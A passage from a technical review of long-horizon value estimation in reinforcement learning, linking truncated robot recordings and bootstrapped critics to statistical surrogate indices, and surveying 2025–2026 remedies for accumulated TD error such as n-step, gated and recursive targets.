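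Wang, Bowden and colleagues (2026), in *Offline Policy Evaluation for Manipulation Policies via Discounted Liveness Formulation*, based their method on such resemblances. Half of their robot recordings ended in success and half ran out of time. They first computed values for states in the successful recordings, based on the number of steps left until success. If a state in a timed-out recording resembled one of these states, the method gave it a better value and passed that value back to the states before it. If no state in a timed-out recording resembled one from a success, the method treated the whole recording as a failure.

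In one test, people steered a robot arm to fold a towel, with a limit of 300 steps. Wang and colleagues measured how often the critic correctly predicted that a successful attempt would finish within the number of steps it actually took. Their method scored more than twice as high as the next best. It did slightly worse at recognising timed-out attempts as out of reach, which they attribute to states that look alike but lead to different outcomes. Some of these apparent mistakes may not be mistakes, because some timed-out attempts might have succeeded with more time.

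Their method did less well on a task where a simulated arm had to place a square nut on a peg. Similar images are useful only if they are followed by similar outcomes, but successful and failed attempts often looked the same until the nut slipped, and the policy could not recover from a slip.

The problem is worse when a consequence never appears in any recording. Suppose operators can run a machine gently, earning 1 per step, or hard, earning 1.2. Running it hard always breaks a bearing at step 150, and the one-time repair costs 100. Every recording starts with a new bearing and stops at step 100, so the repair always comes 50 steps after the recording ends.

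| Value with γ = 0.99 | Gentle | Hard |
|---|---|---|
| From the start, counting the cut as the end | 63.4 | 76.1 |
| From the start, bootstrapping as if nothing changes after the cut | 100 | 120 |
| True value from the start | 100 | 97.9 |
| True value at the cut | 100 | 59.5 |

Running gently is better, but both methods favour running hard. The penalty never appears in a training target, so the critic's value at the cut is a guess based on earlier states that looked similar. More recordings of the same kind will not correct an estimate of 120, because it already satisfies every equation available to the learner (1.2 + 0.99 × 120 = 120).

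Longer recordings would include the penalty, but so would recordings of the same length that start later. If some begin at step 60 with a worn bearing, they run to step 160 and include the repair. Bootstrapping can then carry the penalty back to the first step. Pardo and colleagues also recommend varying the starting states, because short episodes from a fixed start may never reach much of the state space.

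This remedy works only if the state reflects the wear. If the sensors give the same readings for a new bearing and a worn one, the critic's estimates cannot distinguish the machines that are about to break. Statisticians face the same problem when deciding whether a short-run measurement, called a surrogate, can replace a long-run outcome.

*Rollout Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Large Language Models* (2026) makes a similar distinction for language models, where truncation is safe only if the learning signal does not depend on how the attempt ends. In one method it covers, a teacher model scores every piece of text, so the model being trained can learn from the opening of a response alone, but this method failed on tasks where the horizon mattered.

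### How much the missing part can weigh

Discounting limits how much the omitted rewards can matter. If no reward is larger in size than r_max, then the rewards beyond a cut k steps away can change the return by at most

γᵏr_max + γᵏ⁺¹r_max + … = γᵏ·r_max/(1 − γ)

For the machine that earns 1 per step, this is 36.6 at 100 steps before the cut, which is the difference between 63.4 and 100. At ten steps before the cut, it is 90.4, so a window long enough for its first state is still far too short for its last ones.

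In *Actor-Critic Pretraining for Proximal Policy Optimization*, Kernbach, Elsheikh and colleagues (2026) use this bound to decide how long to keep recording. They train a critic on observed returns before reinforcement learning begins, and let attempts run past the normal limit until the omitted part of the return is smaller than a chosen tolerance. With γ = 0.99, rewards of at most 1 and a tolerance of 1, that takes 459 extra steps. With γ = 0.999, it takes 6,905, or nearly two minutes at the shirt robot's 60 steps per second.

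The guarantee depends on knowing r_max for unrecorded rewards. The recordings of the machine running hard contain no reward above 1.2, which suggests that the omitted part is at most 43.9 from the first step. If the repair cost 1,000 instead of 100, it would lower the value from the first step by 221, which exceeds that bound. Using 1,000 as r_max would give a valid bound of about 36,600, but that is too loose to help choose between running gently and running hard.

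The formula also assumes that the learner counts the return after the cut as 0. If the learner bootstraps instead, the critic's error at the cut carries back to a state k steps earlier, scaled by γᵏ, and the formula does not limit that error. With γ = 1, as in the phone experiments, the formula gives no limit, although the judge's score caps the return at 1 in those experiments.

Finally, the bound applies to discounted rewards. With γ = 0.99, a loss of 10,000 that arrives 1,000 steps later lowers the current value by only 0.43. This loss would pass Kernbach and colleagues' test with a tolerance of 1, and a policy trained on this objective would incur it to gain an extra reward of 1 now.

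## When a prediction can replace a long-run outcome

Readings taken at step 100 can predict the repair of the machine that is run hard only if they reflect the wear on its bearing. More generally, present measurements can stand in for a result years away only if they capture every way the action affects the outcome. The relationship between the measurements and the outcome must also stay the same, and it must be present in past data.

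Reinforcement learning and statistics each have a formal version of the requirement on the measurements. The two versions differ mainly in what they allow to happen after the measurement.

### The Markov property and Prentice's criterion

In reinforcement learning, the demand is the Markov property, the same condition that makes the Bellman equation exact. In symbols, the earlier history adds nothing to the current state and action:

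P(sₜ₊₁, rₜ | sₜ, aₜ) = P(sₜ₊₁, rₜ | sₜ, aₜ and everything before)

If the state is Markov, an earlier action can affect the future only by changing the present state, so V(s) can replace the rewards from the rest of the episode.

The statistical version comes from medicine, where a trial of a cancer drug can measure tumour size long before it can measure survival. In 1989 the biostatistician Ross Prentice proposed a criterion for when such a surrogate is valid. Among people with the same surrogate values S and the same background characteristics X, the long-run outcome Y must not depend on the treatment W:

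P(Y | S, X, W = 1) = P(Y | S, X, W = 0)

Tumour size can stand in for survival only if two patients with the same background and equally large tumours have the same chances of survival, whether or not they took the drug. If the drug also damages the heart, tumour size alone is not enough, because the drug then affects survival in a way that tumour size doesn't measure.

If S has the Markov property and everyone gets the same care after the measurement, S meets Prentice's criterion, but the reverse is not true. For example, some people are more accident-prone than others, which affects how long they live. S can omit accident-proneness and still meet Prentice's criterion, provided it has nothing to do with the drug or the tumour. But S would then lack the Markov property, because a patient's past accidents would help to predict later ones.

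In practice, the most important difference between the Markov property and Prentice's criterion is how they treat later actions. The Markov property can hold while the agent keeps acting, because each new state depends on the action taken in the previous one. Prentice's criterion compares people who differ only in a past treatment, so it usually fails when one group keeps taking the drug.

Even when both conditions hold, a link learned from old data may no longer apply. *The Surrogate Index* (Athey, Chetty and colleagues, 2025) therefore makes a separate assumption, *comparability*, that people with the same S and X have the same distribution of outcomes in the old data as in the new experiment. A critic trained on old recordings needs much the same assumption.

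### The surrogate index

A single measurement rarely captures everything a treatment does, so Athey and colleagues combine many of them into one prediction of the long-run outcome, the *surrogate index*. One of their examples is class size, where the long-run outcome might be graduation from high school and the surrogates might be test scores in mathematics and reading. The procedure has four steps:

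1. Assign pupils at random to small or ordinary classes and record their scores.
2. In older data that contain both scores and graduation, fit a model that predicts graduation from the scores.
3. Apply the model to every pupil in the experiment.
4. Subtract the average prediction for ordinary classes from the average for small ones.

Suppose a linear model fitted to the old data predicts a graduation rate 0.4 percentage points higher for each extra point in mathematics and 0.6 percentage points higher for each extra point in reading. If small classes raise mathematics scores by 5 points and reading scores by 2, the estimated effect on graduation is 5 × 0.4 + 2 × 0.6 = 3.2 percentage points.

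In reinforcement learning terms, the index is a critic trained on observed outcomes, and step 3 bootstraps from the state where the experiment stopped.

*Adaptive experiments with observational data* (2026) uses the same set-up and explains its weakness, which is that neither sample contains the treatment, the surrogate and the long-run outcome together. Prentice's criterion has no testable implications with such data, as Athey and colleagues point out. If small classes also make pupils more persistent, and persistence affects graduation but not test scores, researchers can't detect this from either sample.

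Athey and colleagues therefore tested the method on a California job-training experiment with nine years of outcomes from four sites. They set aside the long-run outcomes at one site, Riverside, and the record of who had received training at the other three, then used those three sites to build an index for Riverside. Six quarters of data were enough for an estimate close to the real nine-year effect on employment, with a standard error 35 percent smaller.

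A prediction can be more precise than the actual outcome because it leaves out chance variation after the sixth quarter. But the standard error does not include any bias from a missing surrogate. Establishing that six quarters were enough also required nine years of outcomes. Athey and colleagues suggest that researchers build a library of surrogates that have worked for each kind of programme.

### More clicks, fewer users

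Suppose a website tests sending users more notifications, and average clicks rise from 10 to 12 a week. In the site's old data, retention, the share of users still active after six months, is 1.5 percentage points higher for each extra weekly click. The surrogate index therefore predicts a retention gain of 3 percentage points.

This prediction is wrong for two reasons. First, people with more free time both click more and stay longer, and each click causes only 0.5 of the 1.5 points, so two extra clicks raise retention by 1 point. Second, the notifications annoy people, and this annoyance, which nobody measures, lowers retention by 2 points. The real effect is 1 − 2 = −1 point.

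| How the site estimates the effect | Change in retention |
|---|---|
| Old link between clicks and retention | +3 |
| Old link, with annoyance measured | +1 |
| True effect of clicking, annoyance unmeasured | +1 |
| True effect of clicking, with annoyance measured | −1 |

Correcting only one fault still gives the wrong sign. Adding a million users to the test would only narrow the margin of error around +3.

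*Nonparametric Jackknife Instrumental Variable Estimation and Confounding Robust Surrogate Indices* (2024) divides Prentice's criterion into the two requirements that fail here. No hidden factor may influence both the short-run and the long-run outcome, and the short-run measurements must capture the treatment's whole effect on the long-run outcome. Recording more short-run measurements, such as how many users mute their notifications, helps capture the annoyance but does not remove the influence of free time.

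Average engagement can rise while retention falls, even when the treatment affects retention only through engagement, as Bibaut, Kallus and colleagues (2023) explain in *Long-Term Causal Inference with Imperfect Surrogates using Many Weak Experiments*. Suppose half of a streaming service's users are loyal and half are close to cancelling. A change adds three hours a week to the loyal users' viewing, but their retention stays the same because they were staying anyway. It cuts the other users' viewing by an hour a week, which lowers their retention by 4 points. Across all users, average viewing rises by an hour a week and retention falls by 2 points. Statisticians call this the *surrogate paradox*.

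Companies that have run many experiments can do better than fitting a curve to old user data. Because users are assigned at random, a treatment can change how much they click without changing how much free time they have. Comparing effects on clicks with effects on retention across past experiments can therefore isolate the effect of clicking on retention. A simple regression on those effects is still biased if the effects are small, because a treatment group that happens to contain more people with free time will show both more clicks and higher retention. Bibaut and colleagues split each experiment's users into parts and measure the two effects in different parts, so that the chance errors are unrelated. Their method needs further assumptions, including a limit on how much the surrogate's effect varies between groups of users.

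### Discounts at a newspaper

A company that only has to choose between actions can tolerate some error in the predicted effects. In *Targeting for long-term outcomes*, Yang, Eckles and colleagues (2020) prove that the choices will be right if the effect predicted from the index has the right sign for every type of customer.

An experiment at *The Boston Globe* tested the method. In August 2018, 806 of about 45,000 digital subscribers received a discount from $6.93 to $4.99 a week for eight weeks. They were chosen at random, with a higher chance of selection for subscribers who seemed likely to cancel. The surrogates were each subscriber's payments over the next six months and the number of articles read in each of 20 sections of the website. A model fitted to older subscriber records used these to predict revenue, and a second model was trained to choose which subscribers should get a discount.

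After 18 months, Yang and colleagues could work out whom they would have targeted if they had known the actual revenue. Measured by that revenue, the surrogate-based choices earned an estimated $8 less per subscriber than these choices would have, with a 95 percent confidence interval from $24 less to $5 more. The two sets of choices agreed for 72 percent of subscribers. Targeting on only the first one or six months of revenue did not detectably beat giving no discounts.

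Using the index to target discounts beat giving no discounts, except when the index used only one month of data. Subscribers were still paying the reduced price after a month, so the data didn't include how they reacted when the discount ended.

The confidence interval rules out a large loss from using surrogates, but not a modest one. A loss of $24 is about 4 percent of what a full-price subscriber pays in 18 months. Yang and colleagues also report a gain of $4–5 million over three years from this experiment and a second one, but that figure is the index's prediction. Only the 18-month comparison tests the index against money received.

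### Treatments that continue

The *Globe*'s discount ended after eight weeks, but a new app design or a daily medicine usually continues after the experiment ends. *Inferring the Long-Term Causal Effects of Long-Term Treatments from Short-Term Experiments* (Tran, Bibaut and Kallus, 2024) shows that, for a continuing treatment, the surrogate index gives the effect of stopping the treatment when the surrogates are measured. The index is built on old data from people who never had the treatment, so it predicts long-run outcomes without further treatment.

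Suppose a feature earns an extra $1 per subscriber each month it is in place and has no lasting effect on subscribers. After a one-month experiment, the two groups look identical, so the index predicts no further gain and the estimated total is $1 per subscriber. But with γ = 0.99 per month, keeping the feature permanently is worth $100 per subscriber, like the machine that earns 1 per step.

Tran and colleagues instead compare two policies, one that always treats and one that never does. They learn a Q-function for each from the experiment's own transitions, using temporal-difference methods:

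effect = (1 − γ) × average of [Q_always(s, treat) − Q_never(s, don't treat)]

The factor 1 − γ turns a discounted total into an average per period. In the example, every target for Q_always includes the extra dollar and the critic's estimate under continued treatment. The difference between the two Q-functions therefore settles at $100, or $1 a month. The method needs no old data on long-run outcomes.

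For a prediction to replace the long-run outcome, the state must have the Markov property, the treatment's effects must stay stable over time, and the experiment must include treated and untreated people in every relevant state. The effects may not be stable if they come from novelty. If the extra dollar disappears after three months, the feature is worth $2.97, but the estimate from the one-month experiment is still $100.

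Tran and colleagues tested the method on a simulated streaming service, using two periods of data. Its estimates matched the true effects of treatments lasting from one period to 120, while a surrogate index using the same data was right only for the one-period treatment. When the researchers hid a variable that drove the state, the Q-based estimates became much too low. In a simulator of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, the method was mostly accurate, but less so for short treatments, where it relies on a rougher approximation. These results show that the method works when its assumptions roughly hold, but not how often they hold for real products and patients.

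Policies that keep choosing new actions are even harder to evaluate, especially when some of those actions never occur in the old data. In *Predicting Long Term Sequential Policy Value Using Softer Surrogates*, Nam, Nie and colleagues (2024) observe the new policy for a few steps and use old full-length recordings to predict the rest. They assume *soft surrogacy*, which means that, given what happened in those first steps, the expected future return is the same under the new policy as under the old one. This can hold even if a new drug helps more patients improve in the first five days, as long as improved patients do equally well afterwards on either treatment. The assumption fails if the policies diverge later. For example, two policies might take the same path until the last step, where one earns 100 and the other earns nothing, so observing only the earlier steps could not distinguish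 them.

They tested this on simulators of HIV treatment and sepsis, with 500 short runs of the new policy in each.

| | HIV (200 steps) | Sepsis (20 steps) |
|---|---|---|
| True value of old policy | 337.01 | −0.178 |
| True value of new policy | 404.87 | −0.006 |
| Reported error, shortest window | 68–72 (10 steps) | 0.03–0.04 (2 steps) |
| Reported error, longest window | 54–58 (50 steps) | 0.01–0.02 (4 steps) |

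Nam and colleagues label these mean squared errors, but three crude methods in the HIV test have errors between 404 and 405, which is what an unsquared error would be for a prediction near zero. The difference matters when comparing the method with a guess, made without data, that the new policy is worth the same as the old. That guess has an unsquared error of 68 for HIV and a squared error of 0.03 for sepsis. Whichever measure the figures use, the method did no better than the guess in one of the two simulators at the shortest window. It improved with longer windows, but after 50 steps of the HIV test, extending the last observed reward did better, with an error of 32.

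### What practitioners trust

Large online platforms have enough completed experiments to check the assumptions directly. *Many Hands Make Light Work* (Hartog, Lei and colleagues, 2026) examined 196 experiments at the delivery company DoorDash, predicting effects on day 55 from effects on days 6 to 19. If Prentice's criterion and comparability both held and the relationships were linear, the same formula would project both the control group's averages and the treatment effects. A statistical test rejected the hypothesis that one formula fits both (p = 0.000023).

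Hartog and colleagues therefore predict the long-run effect directly from the short-run effects, using past experiments whose early effects followed a similar path. This gave smaller errors than predicting each group's long-run outcome and taking the difference. They had only group averages, so they could not compare their method with a full surrogate index. Kallus and Mao (2020) are more critical, writing in *On the role of surrogates in the efficient estimation of treatment effects* that strong surrogate conditions "almost always fail in practice".

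A failed assumption does not always lead to a bad decision. *Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) gathered the views of 26 experts from 15 online platforms and four universities. Most did not see short-run and long-run effects with opposite signs as a common problem. In 200 tests at Netflix, the decision after two weeks would have matched the decision after two months 95 percent of the time.

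However, two months may be too short to catch the worst cases. Facebook removed some of its quality signals, including one against clickbait, for a random group of users. These users were more active than others after one month but less active after two years. According to the experts, reversals are more common with changes to content quality, aggressive monetization in games, and some pricing experiments.

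The experts reported that the simplest surrogate, the short-run effect on the same metric, is often hard to beat. They distrusted indices fitted to old user data because hidden factors, such as free time, are hard to rule out. In a 21-month advertising experiment at the music service Pandora, methods based on such data sometimes got even the sign of the effect wrong. The experts were also wary of complicated models, since decision-makers want to know why an index moved. They had similar doubts about narrow confidence intervals that don't account for bias. Still, two organisations that used such indices found that the indices usually led to the same launch decisions as the long-run results.

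Where possible, the experts preferred surrogates learned from past experiments, and only for new experiments of the same kind. Even these surrogates can stop predicting the long-run outcome once a team starts optimizing for them. If engagement at seven days has predicted engagement at 60 days, a team can raise seven-day engagement by sending a notification every seven days, but it has no reason to expect 60-day engagement to rise as well.

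Sigerson and colleagues conclude that there is no substitute for a well-run long-term experiment, including for checking surrogates. Few platforms have many such experiments, and the ones they have are not typical, because teams tend to stop an experiment early when a change is obviously bad. As a result, there is least evidence about harmful changes, where an overoptimistic surrogate would do the most damage.

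## How errors add up over a long horizon

A surrogate index bootstraps once, at the point where the experiment stopped, while a critic trained on one-step targets bootstraps at every step, or at least 3,600 times in a shirt-hanging attempt. Small errors along that chain of estimates can add up to a large error.

### Value error as a sum of residuals

Xu, Srivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Horizon-Scalable Q-Learning*, give an exact formula for the total in a simple case. The policy always makes the same choice in the same state, each action always has the same result, and there is no discounting. Write Qₜ for the critic's estimate at step t and Qπₜ for the true value. The *residual* eₜ is the estimate minus its one-step target, which is the TD error with its sign reversed:

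eₜ = Qₜ − (rₜ + Qₜ₊₁)

The true values satisfy the Bellman equation, so Qπₜ = rₜ + Qπₜ₊₁. Subtracting this from Qₜ = rₜ + Qₜ₊₁ + eₜ cancels the reward. With εₜ = Qₜ − Qπₜ for the value error, what remains is

εₜ = eₜ + εₜ₊₁

The same equation holds at the next step, and the one after. Substituting repeatedly until the episode ends at step H, where the value is known and the error is 0, gives

εₜ = eₜ + eₜ₊₁ + … + e_(H−1)

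For any critic at any stage of training, the value error at a step therefore equals the sum of the residuals from that step to the end. In the chain of A, B and C, the estimates after the first episode are 0, 0 and 0.5, so the residuals are 0 at A, −0.5 at B and −0.5 at C. They add up to −1, which is the value error at A.

How large the sum becomes depends on whether the residuals cancel. If they are independent and average zero, their variances add, and the typical error at the start is

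start-state error ≈ √(H × TD loss)

where the TD loss is the average squared residual. Residuals of size 0.1 have a TD loss of 0.01, so over 400 steps the error is about √(400 × 0.01) = 2. If all 400 residuals have the same sign, the error is 400 × 0.1 = 40. In a task like hanging the shirt, where the return is always between 0 and 1, even an error of 2 makes the estimate worthless. Keeping the error at the start of a 3,600-step attempt down to 0.1 would take residuals of about 0.0017 if they are independent, and 0.00003 if they share a sign.

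Residuals can share a sign. In an example from Xu and colleagues, every reward is negative and something in the training shrinks the critic's outputs toward zero, so every estimate is slightly too high compared with its target. Neighbouring residuals can also tend to cancel, and then the error grows more slowly than the square root of the horizon. With a table of values and enough training, the residuals vanish and no error accumulates. Neural networks keep some residuals because they fit their targets imperfectly, their training stops early, and their targets come from an outdated target network.

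Discounting multiplies the residual k steps ahead by γᵏ, so distant residuals count for less:

εₜ = eₜ + γeₜ₊₁ + γ²eₜ₊₂ + …

For residuals of size 0.1 over 400 steps, this gives:

| Discount factor | Error if independent | Error if same sign | Present value of a reward of 1, 400 steps away |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.0 | 40 | 1 |
| 0.999 | 1.7 | 33 | 0.67 |
| 0.99 | 0.7 | 9.8 | 0.018 |

With γ = 0.99, a longer task would hardly increase the error, because residuals more than a few hundred steps away have almost no weight. *Chunk-Guided Q-Learning* (Song, Park and Lee, 2026) proves the same limit for a critic whose updates contain random noise, under simplifying assumptions. But discounting shrinks the distant reward even more than it shrinks the error. The independent error is twice the size of the reward the critic is supposed to detect without discounting, and about 40 times the size with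 γ = 0.99.

### The combination lock

In *Horizon Reduction Makes RL Scalable*, Park, Frans and colleagues (2025) looked for this accumulation in a *combination lock*, a task whose true values are easy to calculate. The lock is a row of states with two actions each. The correct action moves the agent to the next state, and the wrong one sends it back to the first. Each step costs 1 point until the agent reaches the last state. The correct action varies randomly from state to state, so the agent has to memorise each one.

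Park and colleagues trained DQN on locks of 256 to 4,096 states, with either one-step or 64-step targets. Using 64-step targets cuts the longest chain from 4,096 links to 64. As the locks got longer, the success rate fell faster with one-step targets. The two versions had similar TD errors, but one-step targets produced much larger value errors, which increased with distance from the end, as the formula predicts. Larger networks, lower learning rates and slower target networks helped little or not at all.

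The data suited the longer targets because each run of 64 recorded actions was either all correct or all wrong, so a good first action was never followed by mistakes. Each version also trained on the data that suited it best, so missing data is unlikely to explain why one-step targets failed.

When Xu and colleagues repeated the test on their own version of the lock, the value error with one-step targets grew about a thousandfold as the chain lengthened from 512 to 4,096 states. If the residuals had stayed the same size, a chain eight times longer should have multiplied the error by about 2.8 for independent residuals, or by 8 for residuals that share a sign. The residuals must therefore have grown. The square-root estimate describes how residuals of a given size combine, but not how large they will be when a network trains on a longer task.

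### A billion transitions

Park and colleagues also tested whether more data would solve the problem. They used four hard simulated tasks: walking a humanoid robot through a giant maze, solving two versions of a button puzzle with a robot arm, and rearranging eight cubes. For each task they generated data sets of up to a billion recorded steps (transitions), about 1,000 times the usual size. To limit other difficulties, they gave the learners exact positions instead of camera images and removed test goals that might have fallen outside the data.

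They tried four standard offline methods: two that bootstrap one step at a time, one that learns Monte Carlo values, and one that only imitates the recorded behaviour. None solved all four tasks, and every method failed completely on the eight cubes. Success rates often levelled off far below 100 percent as the data grew. The same methods generally did well with two cubes or a smaller puzzle, using data from the same scripts. This suggests that the implementations worked and that the scripts produced useful behaviour. It is weaker evidence that the data were sufficient for eight cubes, because eight cubes can be arranged in far more ways than two.

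Larger networks did not solve the problem either. They improved results on some tasks, but not on the eight cubes. The largest had 591 million parameters, up to 35 times as many as the standard networks, and took eight days to train. Park and colleagues also tried a different network architecture, ten critics instead of two, larger batches and five times as much training, among other changes. Several of these helped in the maze, but none helped much across all four tasks.

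Switching from one-step to n-step returns, with networks of the same size, made a much larger difference. Jeon and Lee (2026), in *Recursive Value Learning for Long-Horizon Offline Goal-Conditioned RL*, report these success rates, in percent, for the same tasks with a billion transitions:

| Task | One-step targets | n-step targets | Monte Carlo | Subgoals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humanoid maze | 3 | 78 | 79 | 42 |
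| Puzzle with 20 buttons | 19 | 92 | 47 | 90 |
| Puzzle with 24 buttons | 13 | 53 | 37 | 55 |
| Eight cubes | 0 | 0 | 0 | 15 |

The last column is for a method by Park and colleagues in which one policy picks an intermediate goal and another tries to reach it. The method's critic also uses n-step targets.

The first three rows fit the idea that accumulated error was holding back one-step learning, since the data and the task stayed the same while the number of links shrank. The last row shows that accumulated error is not the only obstacle, because Monte Carlo learning, which doesn't bootstrap, also failed on the eight cubes. Park and colleagues argue that long tasks also make the policy harder to learn, because the best action depends in a more complicated way on a distant goal than on a nearby one. In their experiments, only methods that split the task into subgoals had any success with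 eight cubes.

### What longer targets cost

In off-policy learning, the operator's later mistakes affect longer targets. If an operator makes a good movement and then drops the shirt, the drop lowers the long target for that movement, even though the movement didn't cause the drop.

The resulting bias is the sum of the advantages of the recorded actions after the first, measured under the policy the critic is supposed to evaluate. If that policy is close to the best possible, none of these advantages is above zero, so the bias never cancels. Xu and colleagues combine both sources of error in one approximate formula, where Ā is the average advantage of the recorded actions:

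(start-state error)² ≈ (H/n) × TD loss + (1 − 1/n)² × H² × Ā²

A larger n reduces the first term and increases the second. The 400-step example shows both effects, assuming that longer targets still leave residuals of 0.1. Using 64-step targets cuts the start-state error from 2 to about 0.5 if the average recorded action is worth 0.001 less than the policy's own choice, but raises it to about 3.9 if the difference is 0.01.

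Experiments also show that the benefit of longer targets depends on data quality. *Offline Reinforcement Learning with Universal Horizon Models* (Chung, Lee and Oh, 2026) compares a one-step method with TD(λ), which uses longer targets computed along the recorded trajectories. On 50 standard simulated tasks, the average success rate was 35 percent with the one-step method and 52 percent with TD(λ). On 25 tasks with much worse data, both methods averaged 23 percent.

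The best target length can also be short. *Long-Horizon Q-Learning* (Abraham, Shi and Finn, 2026) used the same humanoid maze with its standard data set. The robot never succeeded with one-step targets, but it succeeded in 38.4 percent of attempts with four-step targets and 6.1 percent with 64-step targets. In that data set, the robot explores the maze rather than heading for the test goals, so long stretches of a recording often lead in the wrong direction.

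### Remedies from 2026

One remedy is to decide separately for each recorded action whether a target should continue through it. Xu and colleagues do this with a *gate*. A model trained to imitate the data proposes several alternative actions, and the critic scores them. The target continues through the recorded action only if the critic rates it at least as highly as the best proposal. Otherwise the target stops there and uses the critic's estimate:

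Yₜ = rₜ + γV(sₜ₊₁) + γcₜ₊₁[Yₜ₊₁ − Q(sₜ₊₁, aₜ₊₁)]

Here Yₜ is the target, V is the critic's estimate for the policy it is evaluating, and c is 1 if the gate is open and 0 if it is closed. Yₜ is the one-step target when every gate is closed and an uncorrected multi-step target when every gate is open. The rule doesn't need the probability ratios that older corrections use, which are hard to calculate for the policies now common in robotics.

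On combination locks with occasional wrong actions in the data, gated targets had smaller value errors than one-step or 64-step targets at every length. On six groups of simulated robot tasks, they averaged a 74 percent success rate, compared with 49 percent for eight-step targets. The same method without the gate did worst.

A shorter chain can explain only a small part of this gain. The gate closed immediately for 77 percent of targets, and another 17 percent covered two steps. The average length was below 1.5 steps, which by the formula above would reduce the accumulated error by less than a fifth. Xu and colleagues attribute the improvement to choosing the right targets to extend. But the gate relies on the critic's ranking of actions, so if the critic overrates a recorded mistake, the target will continue through it.

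Abraham and colleagues keep one-step targets and use longer stretches of the recording to check the critic's estimates. Acting as well as possible from now on cannot be worse, on average, than copying the recorded actions for a while and then acting as well as possible. Their method penalizes the critic only when its estimates violate this inequality.

Suppose each step has a reward of −1, a recording goes from A to B in ten steps, and the critic's highest estimate for any action at B is −50. The recorded action at A must then be worth at least −60. If the critic's estimate for that action is −75, the penalty pushes it up. The penalty can also lower an estimate at B. If the critic's estimate for the recorded action at B is −20, the best action at A must be worth at least −30. If the critic's estimate for the best action at A is −45, the penalty pushes the estimate at B down.

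Bad recorded actions do little harm with this method. If the robot wandered for 30 steps between A and B, the recording shows only that A is worth at least −80, and an estimate of −75 already satisfies that bound. In the humanoid maze, where one-step learning solved nothing, this method succeeded in 75.7 percent of attempts with 64-step stretches. Each training update took about 5 percent longer.

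The inequality holds only on average, but each penalty uses a single recording. If a gamble pays 1 or 0 with equal chance, a recorded win can push its estimated value above 0.5, and the penalty does not push it back down after a loss. To test this, Abraham and colleagues added random noise to the robots' actions. Their method still did at least as well as one-step learning at every noise level.

In *action chunking*, the critic evaluates a run of several actions as if it were one. With chunks of 25 actions, a 1,000-step task has 40 links. The operator's later choices don't bias the target, because the critic evaluates them as part of the chunk. The drawback is that the robot commits to the whole chunk, so if the shirt slips after the third movement, the robot still makes the other 22. The policy also has to search among far more possibilities, since each chunk combines many actions.

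Song and colleagues try to avoid this drawback by training two critics. One evaluates chunks, and the other evaluates single actions but pays a penalty for straying too far from the first. Only the single-action policy controls the robot. These are their average success rates, in percent:

| | Single actions | Chunks | Both critics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moving objects | 38 | 57 | 76 |
| Walking through mazes | 49 | 8 | 35 |

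Walking requires constant small corrections, so a policy that commits to chunks of actions does badly. Song and colleagues think this made the chunk critic unreliable, and its errors then spread to the single-action critic through the penalty.

Jeon and Lee change the order in which the critic learns. Their method is for tasks where the agent has to reach a goal, so that value depends on the number of steps remaining. If a recording goes from s to g through a midpoint w, the lengths of the two halves add up:

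distance(s, g) = distance(s, w) + distance(w, g)

The learner keeps splitting the recording in half until it reaches single steps, whose length is known. It then trains the critic on the shortest pieces and works up to the whole recording. A stretch of 4,096 steps takes 12 rounds of doubling, while one-step bootstrapping needs 4,095 successive links. This gives only the length of the recorded route, so the learner uses a separate n-step objective to look for shorter routes by combining recordings.

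Fewer rounds do not reduce the number of pieces that can be wrong. Jeon and Lee derive the same order of worst-case error for their method as for n-step targets, since the full distance still depends on the same short pieces. Their method helps by learning those pieces before anything that depends on them. On a combination lock with 2,048 states, the average error on long distances was 9.10 for 64-step targets and 9.14 for recursive learning in random order. When recursive learning started with the short pieces, its error stayed roughly flat as the locks grew, and it was 1.78 at 1,024 states. In the humanoid maze with a billion transitions, recursive learning succeeded in 93 percent of attempts in this order and 18 percent in the reverse order.

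Another approach replaces the recorded continuation with a predicted one. Chung and colleagues train a model to predict which state the current policy would reach n steps later, without simulating the steps in between. On the 25 tasks with poor data, this raised the average success rate from 23 to 39 percent. However, the method depends on an accurate model. In the humanoid maze its success rate was only 10 percent, compared with 46 percent for TD(λ) along the recordings.

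### What remains unsolved

No method has mastered the eight-cube task, even with a billion transitions. Recursive learning succeeds 5 percent of the time, and the subgoal method, the best in Jeon and Lee's comparison, succeeds 15 percent of the time. They point out that the cube tasks are shorter than the humanoid maze, where their method does well, so length alone can't explain the difficulty. Chung and colleagues compared methods on five groups of long tasks, using data sets of ten million transitions. Their own method had the highest average, at only 22 percent.

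Each remedy also has a condition that real tasks may not meet. Jeon and Lee's recursion assumes that an action in a given state always has the same result, and chunks work best when the robot doesn't need to react quickly. n-step targets need recordings that are nearly optimal over short stretches. Park and colleagues say subgoals reduce accumulated error but don't eliminate it, because two levels of policy only shorten the chain. They cite theoretical work suggesting that long horizons need not make learning fundamentally harder, but nobody has yet turned that result into a practical method for neural networks.

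The best remedy is also unclear. When Xu and colleagues gave each method the same number of targets per update, gated targets averaged 74 percent and the inequality method averaged 62 percent. But gated targets reached only 28 percent in the humanoid maze, where Abraham and colleagues report 75.7 percent for the inequality method with longer stretches and a different training set-up. Almost all of this evidence comes from simulators, and much of it from the same collection of tasks.

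### When errors grow instead of adding up

In the examples with fixed residuals, errors only add up, but errors can grow without limit when a learner combines bootstrapping, off-policy data and function approximation. Researchers call this combination the *deadly triad*.

A standard example has two states, A and B. State A leads to state B, the episode ends after B, and there are no rewards, so both true values are 0. The critic has a single parameter w and estimates V(A) = w and V(B) = 2w. Both estimates would be correct if w were 0. Suppose w starts at 1, with γ = 0.99 and a learning rate of 0.1.

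At A, the target is 0.99 × 2w = 1.98w and the estimate is w, so the TD error is 0.98w. The update adds a tenth of that to w, an increase of 9.8 percent. Raising w raises V(B) by twice as much, so the target moves further from the estimate. After 10 updates at A, w is about 2.5, and after 50 it is about 107.

Updates at B shrink w back toward 0. The target there is 0, so the TD error is −2w. The learning rule multiplies this error by 2 because V(B) changes twice as fast as w, so each update cuts w by 40 percent. An agent that learns from its own episodes visits B once for every visit to A. Each episode then multiplies w by 1.098 × 0.6, or about 0.66, and w shrinks to 0. If the data come from another source and contain six steps from A for every step from B, each round multiplies w by 1.098⁶ × 0.6, or about 1.05, and w grows without bound.

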